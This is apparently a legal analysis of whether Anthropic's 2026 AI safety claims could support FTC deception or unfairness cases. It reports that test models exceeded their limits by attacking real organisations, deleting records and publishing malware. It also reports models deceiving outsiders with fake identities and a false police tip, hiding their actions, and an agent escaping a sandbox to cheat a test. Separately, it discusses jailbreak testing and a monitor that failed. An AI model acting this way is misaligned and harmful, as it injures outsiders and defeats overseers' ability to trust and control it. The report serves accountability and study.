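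Test results may also fail to carry over to real use simply because the training doesn't generalize. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A model trained to behave well in situations that resemble its tests can score well and still misbehave elsewhere. Workado's detector failed in roughly this way when it moved from essays to ordinary prose.

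When a company claims that tests prove something, the law looks to the opinion of specialists, and Lindsey's statement is useful evidence of that opinion. The statement would make it hard for Anthropic to argue that experts accept good test scores as proof of good behaviour in general. It does not show that any particular claim was false, because Lindsey was describing a common problem in training, not the results for Fable, and wrote it about six months after the June launch. An investigator would want to know whether people at Anthropic already held this view in June.

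Readers of the public reports also cannot see some of the most important evidence. METR had access to internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. The same month, METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the report had understated the acceleration.

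The law requires a company to have evidence for its claims, but not to publish it, so redacting a report does not make a claim unsubstantiated. The FTC could demand the full text. METR's work also compares well with the report Evolv advertised, because METR criticised the company it was assessing and readers knew that evidence was missing. Still, outsiders have to take METR's judgement partly on trust, so its reports are weaker support for a public claim than a study anyone can check.

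METR's criticism is evidence that the August report was inaccurate on one subject, in a way that made the risk look smaller. Whether Anthropic had a reasonable basis for what it wrote depends on what its staff knew in August, and METR's published conclusion does not settle that. The criticism would also be a weak basis for a consumer-protection case, because few customers choose Claude based on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research.

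AI safety has no counterpart to the randomised trial, the test that decided the POM case. The FTC could argue that developers should therefore make no strong safety claims, since POM's difficulty in getting better evidence did not excuse it. Anthropic could answer that an impossible standard would stop developers from telling customers anything useful about safeguards. The court raised a similar objection to requiring two trials. Both arguments lead to much the same advice, which is that a developer may report what it tested and found if it states the limits plainly, but should avoid wording that turns the result into a general assurance.

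### What 950 out of 1,000 shows

Suppose the imaginary developer Larkmere builds a safeguard. Larkmere collects a very large set of harmful requests, picks 1,000 at random and sends each to the model as a single message. The safeguard stops 950 of them, or 95%.

Another random 1,000 would probably give a slightly different number. The standard error, which estimates this variation, is √(0.95 × 0.05 ÷ 1,000), or about 0.69 percentage points. Multiplying it by 1.96 gives a margin of error of about 1.4 points at the conventional 95% confidence level. The true rate for the whole collection therefore plausibly lies between about 93.6% and 96.4%, so Larkmere has measured it quite precisely.

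At a 95% block rate, about 500 of 10,000 similar requests would get through, though sampling error means the number could easily be anywhere from about 365 to 635. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the requests are for, because 500 crude phishing emails would be a nuisance, but a single working recipe for a biological weapon could be a catastrophe.

The calculation also assumes that real requests resemble the test requests, but attackers have an incentive to make theirs different. An attacker whose first request fails can also rephrase it. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker who made 20 attempts would have a 64% chance of getting through at least once. Successful methods also spread. Suppose one of the 50 requests that passed used a disguise that almost always works, and people copy it in 2,000 of the next 10,000 attempts. If all 2,000 passed, along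 with 5% of the other 8,000, then 2,400 attempts would succeed, and the same safeguard would now stop only 76% of attempts.

A bigger test would not fix this. If Larkmere sent 100,000 requests from the same collection and stopped 95,000, it would narrow the range to about 94.9–95.1% but would learn nothing about requests outside the collection. It would do better to pay skilled people to attack the safeguard, let them learn from each failure, and report how long they took to break it.

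Larkmere could describe its result in several ways:

| Wording | What the law would require | Does the test support it? |
|---|---|---|
| "In our June test, the safeguard stopped 950 of 1,000 harmful single-message requests." | The test it describes | Yes, unless Larkmere is leaving out a worse result that readers need |
| "Our safeguard blocks 95% of harmful requests." | A reasonable basis for a claim about real use | Not on its own. Larkmere would need evidence that real requests, including attempts at evasion, resemble those in the test. |
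| "Tests prove that our model is safe from misuse." | Evidence that would satisfy experts in the field | No. Fifty requests got through, and the test did not include attackers who adapt. |

Anthropic's claim that a bug bounty found "no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing" resembles the first wording. The company needs records showing that people spent those hours trying, and that no finding met its definition of a universal jailbreak. The result is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. At the same 95% confidence level, it is compatible with an average of one universal jailbreak about every 333 hours, even if the testers were as skilled as real attackers. People around the world could easily spend that long on a popular model soon after its release. Anthropic admits in the same post that complete prevention is "likely impossible", which is consistent with this calculation.

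"Robust enough for a general release" is closer to the second wording. It is partly a judgement, and Anthropic can support it with the bug bounty and the outside tests, which are the right kind of evidence because the testers could adapt. An investigator would want to know what the company meant by "enough". Anthropic would have a good defence if it set a threshold before testing and Fable passed. The same results would be much less persuasive if the company chose the launch date first and decided afterwards that they were good enough.

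"Made safe for general use" is the hardest of Anthropic's phrases to substantiate. Under Ferguson's approach to "bias", Anthropic would need evidence for every reasonable reading of the phrase, including that Fable would not damage a customer's files. Misuse tests do not address that reading, and the system card's warning about reckless actions makes it harder to support, though a low enough rate of such actions could still fit ordinary ideas of safety. Anthropic could have avoided the problem by naming the dangers it had tested for. A claim that Fable was "protected against misuse for hacking and biology" would have needed evidence only about those two dangers.

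## Incidents and safeguards compared with the claims

Nearly all the safety incidents Anthropic disclosed in 2026 happened during tests, and in the most serious ones the testers had switched off the filters that protect its public products. The incidents therefore do not disprove what Anthropic told customers about those filters. They are harder to reconcile with its claim that Mythos 5 behaves better than other developers' models, and with its first account of what went wrong.

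### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) reported OpenAI's explanation that the models were trying to cheat. They got out of a sealed test environment through a previously unknown flaw and correctly inferred that Hugging Face held the answers to the test. The attack took five days, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and the agents broke into several other computers during it.

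An FTC official said this attack had made the agency's concerns more urgent. No Anthropic model was involved, so the attack has no bearing on Anthropic's claims, but it led Anthropic to search its own records.

### Three incidents in tests run with Irregular

Anthropic began that search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and found three incidents by the next day. It disclosed them on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). All three involved test environments from Irregular, an outside company that builds hacking exercises for AI models. Each model had to break into an invented company's network and find a hidden piece of data. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but the models did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, and they attacked real organisations.

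- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose web address matched the name of its fictional target. Over four runs it took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In every run its written reasoning eventually recognised that the company was real, and it carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public code library. The software was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems.
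- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

The victims were outside organisations and perhaps the people whose data they held, not Claude's users. According to Anthropic, the tests ran on separate equipment with no access to its customers' data. Anthropic notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. The two it managed to reach had not noticed the attacks.

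The models had been through their usual safety training but ran without the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic adds to public products. All three incidents happened in the kind of tests Anthropic runs before releasing a model, so Mythos 5 had probably not yet launched.

CBS News later wrote that agents from both Anthropic and OpenAI had escaped their test environments. OpenAI's models did break out, but Anthropic's used a connection that people had left open, which is better evidence of a careless set-up than of an attempt to escape.

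The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treated the incidents more as a problem with the supply of tests than as separate model failures, because one vendor built all the environments. Irregular's role helps explain how the models got online, but not what they did there. It would also do little to help Anthropic in a deception case, because the truth of a claim about how Claude behaves doesn't depend on who configured the test.

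### Anthropic's revised account in September

On 9 September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems during another of Irregular's tests. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic's first search had missed a batch of transcripts, which the company found in August while collecting records for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

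In the same post, Anthropic changed its explanation of the first three incidents. In July it had said that they were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and that Claude believed its targets were part of a simulation. In September it wrote that Claude's reasoning had been biased towards that belief "despite considerable evidence to the contrary". It added that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said.

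The new explanation came from experiments in which Anthropic restarted the models partway through the incidents and changed the evidence they saw. When the signs of a real target were clearer, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but kept attacking, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In July, Anthropic had cited the research model's decision to stop as one reason for "cautious optimism". That model kept attacking in most of the reruns, so its original restraint may have been luck.

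In its July post, Anthropic said that Opus 4.7 had extracted credentials and gained access to a database. Its September post added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Deletion is a different kind of harm from unauthorised reading, so people who saw only the July account would have thought the attack milder than it was. Anthropic may have learned of the deletion during its longer investigation, and the date it found out would matter to an investigator.

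Anthropic then checked which of its safeguards would have stopped the three original incidents:

| Safeguard | Result |
|---|---|
| Fable 5's hacking classifiers | Would have blocked all three |
| The filter on autonomous actions in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool | Would have blocked two |
| A monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards | Would have caught two, but missed Mythos 5 |
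| New monitors that can block actions as they happen | Caught such behaviour reliably |

The third monitor missed Mythos 5 because the monitor accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated and nothing real was at stake. These results are the best available evidence that Fable's customers had protection the test models lacked, though the tests were Anthropic's own. METR has agreed to investigate independently, initially for eight weeks, with access to transcripts and Anthropic's staff.

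### The UK AI Security Institute's test

UK AISI found similar behaviour in its own test a few days after Anthropic began its search. On 28 July the institute's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system and stopped every run within an hour. Its *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, describes 122 runs in which the institute set seven models a hacking challenge. In ten runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

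In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer into accepting it. It told a real maintainer, "I don't think your warning is fair" (Constantin, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*). After someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no evidence of resulting harm.

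The institute accepted part of the blame. It had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the developers' hacking filters, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the task appear to have no permitted solution. But Mythos 5 also misbehaved in runs where it had the instructions it needed.

According to the institute, these conditions "do not reflect how frontier models are made available to the public". That is clearly true of Fable, but less clearly true of Mythos 5. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* points out that invited partners use Mythos 5 without Fable's classifiers, so the test conditions are much closer to the product those partners use.

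The unauthorised actions took place between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic had stopped its own hacking tests on 23 July and found its three incidents on the 24th, so by then it had evidence of what Mythos 5 might do with an open connection. It is unclear whether Anthropic warned the institute. After the incidents, Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of pre-release models, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), but Mythos 5 had launched in June and was no longer a pre-release model. The institute could also have taken warning from OpenAI's announcement of 21 July.

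In October the institute published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, a study of why the model had behaved this way. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted Mythos 5 in a simulation just before it submitted the malicious code. They edited its notes to make it clearer that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Even after 16 such edits, the model attacked in every sample. When they added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Yet when they asked it directly, with the same notes, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person. Six of the seven models in this experiment, including two of OpenAI's, showed a similar gap between answers and actions, but Mythos 5 gave invalid excuses more often than any other.

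In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published the same day, 23 October, Anthropic agreed that Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of the test and counted nine of its 43 runs in which this happened. The company called the fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026). The institute had found no evidence of harm, but Anthropic wrote that the actions had "impacted real people and organizations". Both can be true, because a maintainer who has to deal with invented critics loses time even if the code never runs.

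XenoSpectrum's *Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) presents improved training and awareness of being tested as competing explanations for why newer Claude models behave better. Anthropic thinks that changes in training probably helped, while Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that part of the improvement comes from newer models noticing that they are being tested.

### Government websites and a false police tip

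On 9 October Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had acted improperly on real websites during tests and internal use, including by exploiting basic software flaws, submitting sensitive forms and getting round restrictions on paid data. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged these cases "significantly less severe" than the hacking incidents and said they had "minimal real-world impact". It did not name the organisations, partly at their request.

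Two incidents soon became known. According to Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, a State Department official said one of Anthropic's test models had submitted 19 visa applications in August and one in May through the department's public form. The department processed none of them, and the model did not hack the department's systems. In Philadelphia, police said they had received a false tip about an unsolved murder. Their system flagged it as spam, and nobody passed it on for investigation.

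The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force whose co-chairs include Ferguson, described the incidents as "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems". It also warned all AI companies that it would not tolerate delayed notification. "Fraudulent" normally implies intent to deceive, but the task force did not accuse anyone at Anthropic of it. The word fits the contents of the forms better than the company's conduct, since the police tip reported a sighting that never happened.

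The police tip is the incident closest to ordinary use. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) notes that it came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic sells to businesses and developers. Anthropic had told the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and nobody had asked it to attack anything. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions forbade it to create accounts, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but did not rule out forms. A customer who let Claude browse the web unsupervised could easily give it instructions with similar gaps.

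### Which claims the incidents affect

The table sets each incident against the kind of claim it touches most directly.

| Incident | Claim it bears on | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face | None of Anthropic's | Untouched |
| Opus 4.7's attack on a company | Effectiveness of safeguards | Untouched, because the product filters were off |
| Mythos 5's malicious software | Comparison with other models; effectiveness of safeguards | Limits the comparison; leaves the claims about Fable's filters untouched |
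| The research model's attack | Effectiveness of safeguards | Untouched, because this was an internal model without product filters |
| The early Opus 4.6's attack | Effectiveness of safeguards | Untouched, because this was an early version in a test without product filters |
| Mythos 5's conduct in the UK test | Comparison with other models | Contradicts a broad reading and limits a narrow one |
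| Haiku 4.5's police tip | Effectiveness of safeguards | Limits any general assurance about ordinary use |
| The visa applications | Effectiveness of safeguards | Limits it slightly, since the model was a test model |

None of the incidents touches Anthropic's privacy promises or its scientific announcements. Nor do they change its description of itself as a safety company.

The June system card's comparison of Mythos 5 with other developers' models is the claim most open to challenge. In the UK test, Mythos 5 acted against outsiders in nine of its 43 runs (21%), while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35 (3%). The gap may overstate the difference because the runs were not independent: later agents reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. The result also comes from a single hard hacking challenge, and OpenAI's own agents had just broken into Hugging Face. It still counts against the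 idea that Mythos 5 behaves better than its rivals in every setting.

The comparison could still be accurate if it refers only to Anthropic's own tests in June. But Anthropic admitted in September that its pre-release checks had given it no warning of misalignment this severe. When it recreated the incidents, it also found that Mythos 5 was more willing to act against outsiders than any other model it tested. The comparison would have been much harder to defend if Anthropic had repeated it after September without mentioning these results.

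Fable's classifiers would have blocked the hacking, so the incidents don't contradict Anthropic's specific claims about the classifiers. A customer who took "made safe for general use" to cover careless behaviour in everyday work has more reason to complain. The system card warned of such behaviour, but Anthropic later said the incidents were more serious than anything it had reported in its system cards.

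If the Mythos 5 incident took place before launch, the transcript was already in Anthropic's files when the company sold Fable as safe. Anthropic says it did not find the transcript until 24 July, which weakens the argument that it knowingly left a serious weakness out of the launch post. An investigator could still ask about substantiation, meaning whether a company has a reasonable basis for a claim about a model's behaviour if nobody has checked the records of its riskiest tests.

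Anthropic also made new claims in its disclosures. On 30 July it said the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour it had found, and on 9 September it reported tests that largely support this. If it ran those tests only after making the claim, they came too late to substantiate it. In September it also said such misbehaviour was unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack. The police tip was a different and less serious kind of misbehaviour, but it shows that Claude can deceive outsiders during an ordinary browsing task.

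On 30 July Anthropic said it would release a transcript of the Mythos 5 incident within a week. On 9 September, 41 days later, it wrote that it was releasing the transcript, so it missed this minor procedural deadline unless it had published a version earlier.

Evidence about products that customers use would be more useful to the FTC than any of these tests. In a September threat report, Anthropic (2026) described cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in which people had abused its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The prospectus's statement that safeguards "have been" circumvented could refer to such cases, since the filters were off in the hacking tests. Fable is not among the models named, so these cases do not contradict the June claims about its safeguards either.

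### Whether the disclosures help or hurt Anthropic

Anthropic can argue that a company trying to conceal problems would not have published these reports. Two of the organisations its models attacked had not noticed, and outsiders might never have learned of the January incident. Anthropic corrected its July account in ways that made the company look worse, and gave METR access to the evidence. This makes a charge of deliberate concealment hard to sustain. A practical argument against treating the reports as admissions of guilt is that developers who expect this will search their records less carefully.

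The dates give a more mixed picture.

| Incident | When it happened | When the company found it | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and the research model | April 2026 at the earliest | 24 July | 30 July |
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | August | 9 September |
| Haiku 4.5's police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 9 October |
| Visa applications | May and August | Late September | 9 October |

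Anthropic usually told the public about a problem within a few weeks of finding it, but finding it took much longer. The police tip was in its logs for 72 days before anyone noticed it, and Anthropic published its report 11 days later. Philadelphia police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Most of that delay shows weak monitoring, which is a safeguard failure but not a false statement to customers.

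Outside organizations also helped bring these incidents to light. Anthropic began its search after OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack, and it found the January incident while preparing records for METR. The UK institute was the first to report the worst conduct by Mythos 5. This does not make Anthropic's reports less honest, but it suggests that outsiders would be unwise to rely on a company to find and report such incidents on its own initiative.

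The FTC has a stronger argument that Anthropic disclosed facts selectively than that it disclosed them late. The July post described the incidents as mainly operational failures, compared them favourably with OpenAI's and did not mention the deleted records. Readers who missed the September correction would have thought better of Claude than the facts justified. In Anthropic's defence, it said in July that the post reflected its current understanding and that it would update the post if details changed.

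The September post raises a similar problem. Anthropic wrote that in the four incidents Claude never tried to coordinate with other agents or hide evidence of its actions. Five weeks earlier, the UK institute had reported that Mythos 5 edited its activity to look harmless and that one agent left messages offering to work with others. Anthropic stated plainly that its post did not cover the UK test, so a careful reader would not have been misled, but a salesperson who quoted the reassurance without that limit could easily mislead a customer.

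Internal records could show whether these omissions were innocent. They could establish when Anthropic's staff first learned that Opus 4.7 had deleted records, and when anyone first saw the police tip and the visa applications. The search of 481 million transcripts took place before 9 September and included many tests unrelated to hacking. If it flagged the police tip or the visa applications, Anthropic had reason to know about that case weeks before late September, when it says it discovered these incidents.

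## When weak safeguards are themselves unfair

The FTC could also bring a case against Anthropic under the ban on unfair practices, which does not require a false statement. It would have to prove that weak safeguards injured consumers. The 2026 incidents fit this theory better than deception, because Anthropic's own models attacked outsiders. But the known damage is small, most of the victims were not Anthropic's customers, and the FTC read the ban narrowly in December 2025 when it set aside its order against Rytr. On the public evidence, an unfairness case over the incidents is possible but would be hard to win.

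### The three parts of the test

Congress added the unfairness test to the FTC Act in 1994. Under *Title 15* of the U.S. Code, the FTC can call a practice unfair only if the practice "causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers", consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. The agency does not have to prove that the company meant harm. It may use established public policy as evidence, but not as its main reason for finding a practice unfair.

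The wording follows a letter the FTC sent to two senators in 1980. According to the letter, substantial injury usually means lost money. Unwarranted risks to health and safety can also count, but hurt feelings ordinarily do not. Small losses add up when many people bear them. A hidden $2 charge on three million bills takes $6 million from customers, though no single customer would sue over it.

The FTC wrote that a significant risk of concrete harm could be enough, though it was not concerned with "trivial or merely speculative harms". It cited a 1973 case against Philip Morris, which had given away sample razor blades in a way that let small children reach them. The danger was not speculative, because it was obvious how a child could be cut.

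On avoidability, the FTC normally expects people to compare products and reject the bad ones. It steps in when a seller hinders that choice, for example by withholding performance data. In the letter, the FTC concedes that people could avoid almost any injury by hiring experts to test everything they buy, but it does not expect them to go to that expense.

The FTC then weighs the injury against the practice's benefits and considers the burdens a remedy would place on society, including weaker incentives to innovate. It once also asked whether the conduct was unethical, but it stopped treating that as a separate ground for unfairness in 1980. The dishonesty of Mythos 5's fake identities therefore would not by itself make a test unfair.

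### Poor data security as an unfair practice

The closest precedents concern companies that let hackers or strangers reach their customers' data. Hackers broke into the hotel company Wyndham's systems three times in 2008 and 2009. They compromised more than 619,000 payment cards and made $10.6 million in fraudulent charges, according to the allegations summarised in Cooley's *Third Circuit Upholds the FTC's Data Security Enforcement Authority* (2015). The FTC blamed Wyndham's failure to use encryption, firewalls and hard-to-guess passwords, according to Gibson Dunn's *Third Circuit Upholding the U.S. Federal Trade Commission's Authority to Regulate Cybersecurity* (2015).

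Wyndham asked the courts to dismiss the case, arguing that the FTC had no authority over cybersecurity and had never told companies which precautions to take. The Third Circuit Court of Appeals unanimously rejected both arguments in *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015). The judges thought a company could work out that the law required it to weigh the likely harm to customers against the cost of better security. They also held that a company can be liable for foreseeable harm even when criminals are the more immediate cause. Wyndham settled in December 2015, so no court decided whether its security had been unfair.

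The FTC's case against Anthropic would be stronger on causation than its case against Wyndham, because no outside criminal helped cause the damage. It would be much weaker on injury, because the FTC could put a dollar figure on Wyndham's breaches, but nobody has published one for Anthropic's incidents.

The FTC eventually lost its case against LabMD, a cancer-testing laboratory in Georgia. A LabMD billing manager had installed file-sharing software on a work computer, which exposed a file with the personal details of about 9,300 patients. The FTC had no evidence that anyone had misused the file. Its administrative judge dismissed the case in 2015 because he found that harm was possible but not likely. The commissioners reversed him in 2016, reasoning that exposing medical information was an injury in itself, and ordered LabMD to maintain a reasonable security programme.

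In 2018 the Eleventh Circuit appeals court cancelled the FTC's order against LabMD as too vague to enforce, because it did not make clear what LabMD had to do. The court assumed without deciding that LabMD's carelessness had been unfair, so it did not reject the theory that weak safeguards can be unfair.

The same court added its own requirement that the FTC base a finding of unfairness on an established source of law, such as a statute or the ordinary law of negligence. This requirement is disputed because Congress barred the FTC from finding a practice unfair "unless" it proves the three parts, but did not say that proving them is enough. *Misinterpreting Section 5(n) of the FTC Act* (2024) discusses the dispute in the FTC's case against Kochava, a company that sells location data. The requirement would be a minor obstacle in a case about AI agents, since carelessly damaging someone else's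 computer is a familiar kind of negligence.

### Whether the victims of a test are consumers

The answer depends on who the victim is.

| Victim | Consumer? | Could the victim have avoided the harm? | Injury known so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company that a model hacked during a test | Doubtful | Perhaps by fixing the flaw, but it had no warning | Stolen credentials and deleted records; no public estimate of the cost |
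| People whose data the hacked company held | Yes | No | A model read and downloaded some of the data; no public report of fraud |
| A customer whose own Claude agent damages files | Yes | Partly, with backups and limited permissions | None among the test incidents |
| A government office that received a false form | Very unlikely | Not easily | A little staff time |

Unlike the small businesses in the Air AI case, which had bought something from the company they accused, the hacked companies had no dealings with Anthropic. The wording of the statute does not help them either. In 1964 the FTC listed injury to "competitors or other businessmen" alongside injury to consumers, but in 1994 Congress mentioned only consumers.

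A victim does not have to be the company's customer, though. The federal appeals court for California and other western states settled this in *FTC v. Neovi* (2010). Neovi ran a website that let people create cheques, and it did too little to verify that they controlled the bank accounts they named. Fraudsters used it to draw money from strangers' accounts. The court held Neovi liable for an unfair practice, although many victims had never heard of the company before the money left their accounts. Anthropic has its headquarters in San Francisco, so this precedent would probably apply to a case brought there.

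The FTC would therefore do better to build a case around the people in the hacked company's database than around the company. Those people are consumers in the everyday sense and could not have protected themselves from a test they knew nothing about. It would be harder to show that they suffered a substantial injury. *Exposure as Distortion* (2019), a law review note, proposes that courts consider how sensitive exposed data is and how far it was exposed, and shift the burden of proof between the two sides. Under that approach, exposure of the several hundred rows that Claude Opus 4.7 reached might count as a substantial injury if they held medical records, but would be unlikely to if they held usernames.

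Anthropic would have a weak argument if it said that a hacked company should have fixed its own security flaws, especially the basic ones that Anthropic's models exploited on some websites. Companies can reasonably be expected to guard against criminals, but failing to do so hardly entitles an AI developer to break in by accident. Courts also ask whether the victim had reason to expect the harm, and before July 2026 few companies had reason to expect an attack from a model in a safety test.

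The FTC can treat a practice as unfair even if the people it hurts are abroad, provided that material conduct took place in the United States. The provision that allows this is due to expire in September 2027.

### How the benefits of testing count

Anthropic's best defence may be that hacking tests protect everyone, because a developer that skips them could unknowingly release a dangerous model. The FTC would probably accept that and still object to how Anthropic ran the tests. The relevant comparison is between testing with an open internet connection and testing without one. Similarly, the court in Wyndham compared weaker security with stronger security, rather than with closing the hotels.

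Suppose an imaginary developer, Larkmere, runs 50 hacking tests a year with an open connection. Each test has a 1% chance of ending in an attack on a real company, which would cost outsiders $2 million on average. The expected harm is 50 × 0.01 × $2 million, or $1 million a year. If Larkmere could seal the connection for $300,000 a year and learn just as much, the open connection would do more harm than good. But if sealed tests would miss flaws that later cost the public $5 million a year, the open connection would be worth its risk.

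Anthropic could not easily make that second argument about its tests with Irregular. The connection was open because of a misunderstanding, not for the sake of realism, so it put outsiders at risk without any intended benefit to the tests. The UK AI Security Institute, by contrast, deliberately allowed access in its test.

A single misunderstanding is also less damning than a pattern of failures, and Wyndham had been breached three times. To make a similar case, the FTC would want to show that Anthropic routinely failed to check that its test environments were sealed, or routinely left transcripts unread. The January incident that Anthropic did not find until August would be useful evidence, as would proof that a simple check would have revealed the open connection.

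### Catastrophic but uncertain risk

The unfairness test is hard to apply to the disaster Anthropic warns about most, an AI system causing mass death. The FTC would have to show that a particular practice is "likely" to cause it, and judges disagree about how probable the harm must be.

In the LabMD case, the FTC's commissioners argued that a practice can be unfair if the possible injury is very large, even if it is unlikely. On that view, a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing a million people would count, since the expected toll is 1,000 deaths. But the Eleventh Circuit said that "likely" could not reasonably include something with a low likelihood when it suspended the order in 2016, before its final decision. Under the U.S. Code, a company can appeal an FTC order in any circuit where it does business. Anthropic sells Claude across the country, so it could probably choose the Eleventh.

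Anthropic's own statements would help the FTC only a little. The company acknowledges some risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, but it rates that risk "low rather than very low", which is almost the opposite of "likely". Amodei's estimate of 10% to 25% is much higher, but it concerns AI as a whole, and the FTC could not trace it to any one company's practice.

The FTC has also declined to act when other bodies were better placed. In its 1980 letter, it said it had rejected a petition about aerosol propellants because scientific and legislative bodies were already studying whether the chemicals were safe. Ferguson took a similar position on AI in April 2026, when he told a Senate committee that the FTC should not become the "general all-purpose AI regulator", according to *US FTC shouldn't be lead AI enforcer, Chairman Ferguson says* (Hughes, 2026).

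A narrower danger might still qualify. If a developer knew that one wording reliably got past its biology filter and left the gap open for months, the risk would be more like that of the razor blades, because it would be a specific hazard within reach of people who could be expected to misuse it. There is no public evidence that Anthropic knowingly left such a gap open.

### Ferguson's remarks on developers' liability

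Ferguson gave his clearest view of the incidents at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, five days before the FTC confirmed its investigation. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *A view from DC* that Ferguson objected to describing AI agents as if they were people, which he saw as a way for companies to escape liability. He argued that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody says, "Oh, what do we do about the tool?" That reasoning fits his suggestion, reported by BNN Bloomberg, that developers should be liable for tests that end in real hacks.

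The comparison rightly holds the developer, not the model, responsible for the damage. It fits Anthropic's conduct less well, because Anthropic told its models to attack an invented company and they attacked real ones. The FTC would need to argue that Anthropic should have foreseen and prevented the attacks, which is closer to alleging carelessness than the deliberate instruction in Ferguson's example.

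The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, is hard to apply to carelessness because prosecutors must prove that the unauthorised access was intentional. In Johnson (2026), *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, Leonard Bailey, who used to lead a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, said he would not look to that law as it stands. Others told Johnson that the FTC could treat hacks by AI agents as unfair or deceptive practices. This makes the FTC more important, especially since, according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026), the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules.

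Each incident strengthens the case that later ones were foreseeable. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who advises on AI governance, told Johnson that only the first company to have such an incident could plausibly plead ignorance. By that standard, Anthropic has a reasonable excuse for the attacks before OpenAI's disclosure in July, unless its staff had noticed the January incident at the time. It has less excuse for the 19 visa applications that one of its models submitted in August, but those did almost no harm.

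Ferguson also said that "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan concludes from this that companies will need detailed logs of who authorised a task and what limits applied, but a single remark is weak support for that conclusion. Anthropic had records of its tests, and its problem was that nobody read the important ones for months.

### Rytr and the liability of toolmakers

Rytr offered an AI service that could, among other things, write customer reviews. In September 2024 the FTC, then led by Lina Khan, accused the company of giving users the means to deceive consumers. It also called the service unfair because it could generate large numbers of reviews without regard for accuracy. Rytr settled and accepted a ban on offering any service for writing reviews. Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented along with Melissa Holyoak. He argued against holding an AI company liable for what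 its tool might do.

On 22 December 2025, the FTC voted 2-0 to reopen and set aside one of its own final consent orders. Mondaq's *The FTC Enters New Chapter in Its Approach to Artificial Intelligence* found only one or two other cases in two decades in which the agency had done this on its own initiative. In its AI Action Plan, the White House had told the FTC to review old orders that unduly burdened AI innovation, but the FTC also gave legal reasons for its decision, which matter more here.

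In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the commissioners wrote that a company can be liable for giving others the means to deceive in at least three situations:

- It supplies the deceptive marketing material itself.
- Its product is inherently deceptive.
- It knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use the product to break the law.

Rytr fit none of them. Some users had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews, but the original complaint did not allege that Rytr knew they were using the reviews to deceive anyone, or even that anyone had published them. The commissioners quoted Ferguson's objection that the same theory would condemn the makers of pencils, printers and billboards.

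The unfairness charge failed because the complaint contained too few facts to show that injury was likely, let alone substantial. The complaint also discounted Rytr's legitimate uses without evidence, although its own description of the service showed that a customer could use it to draft an honest review.

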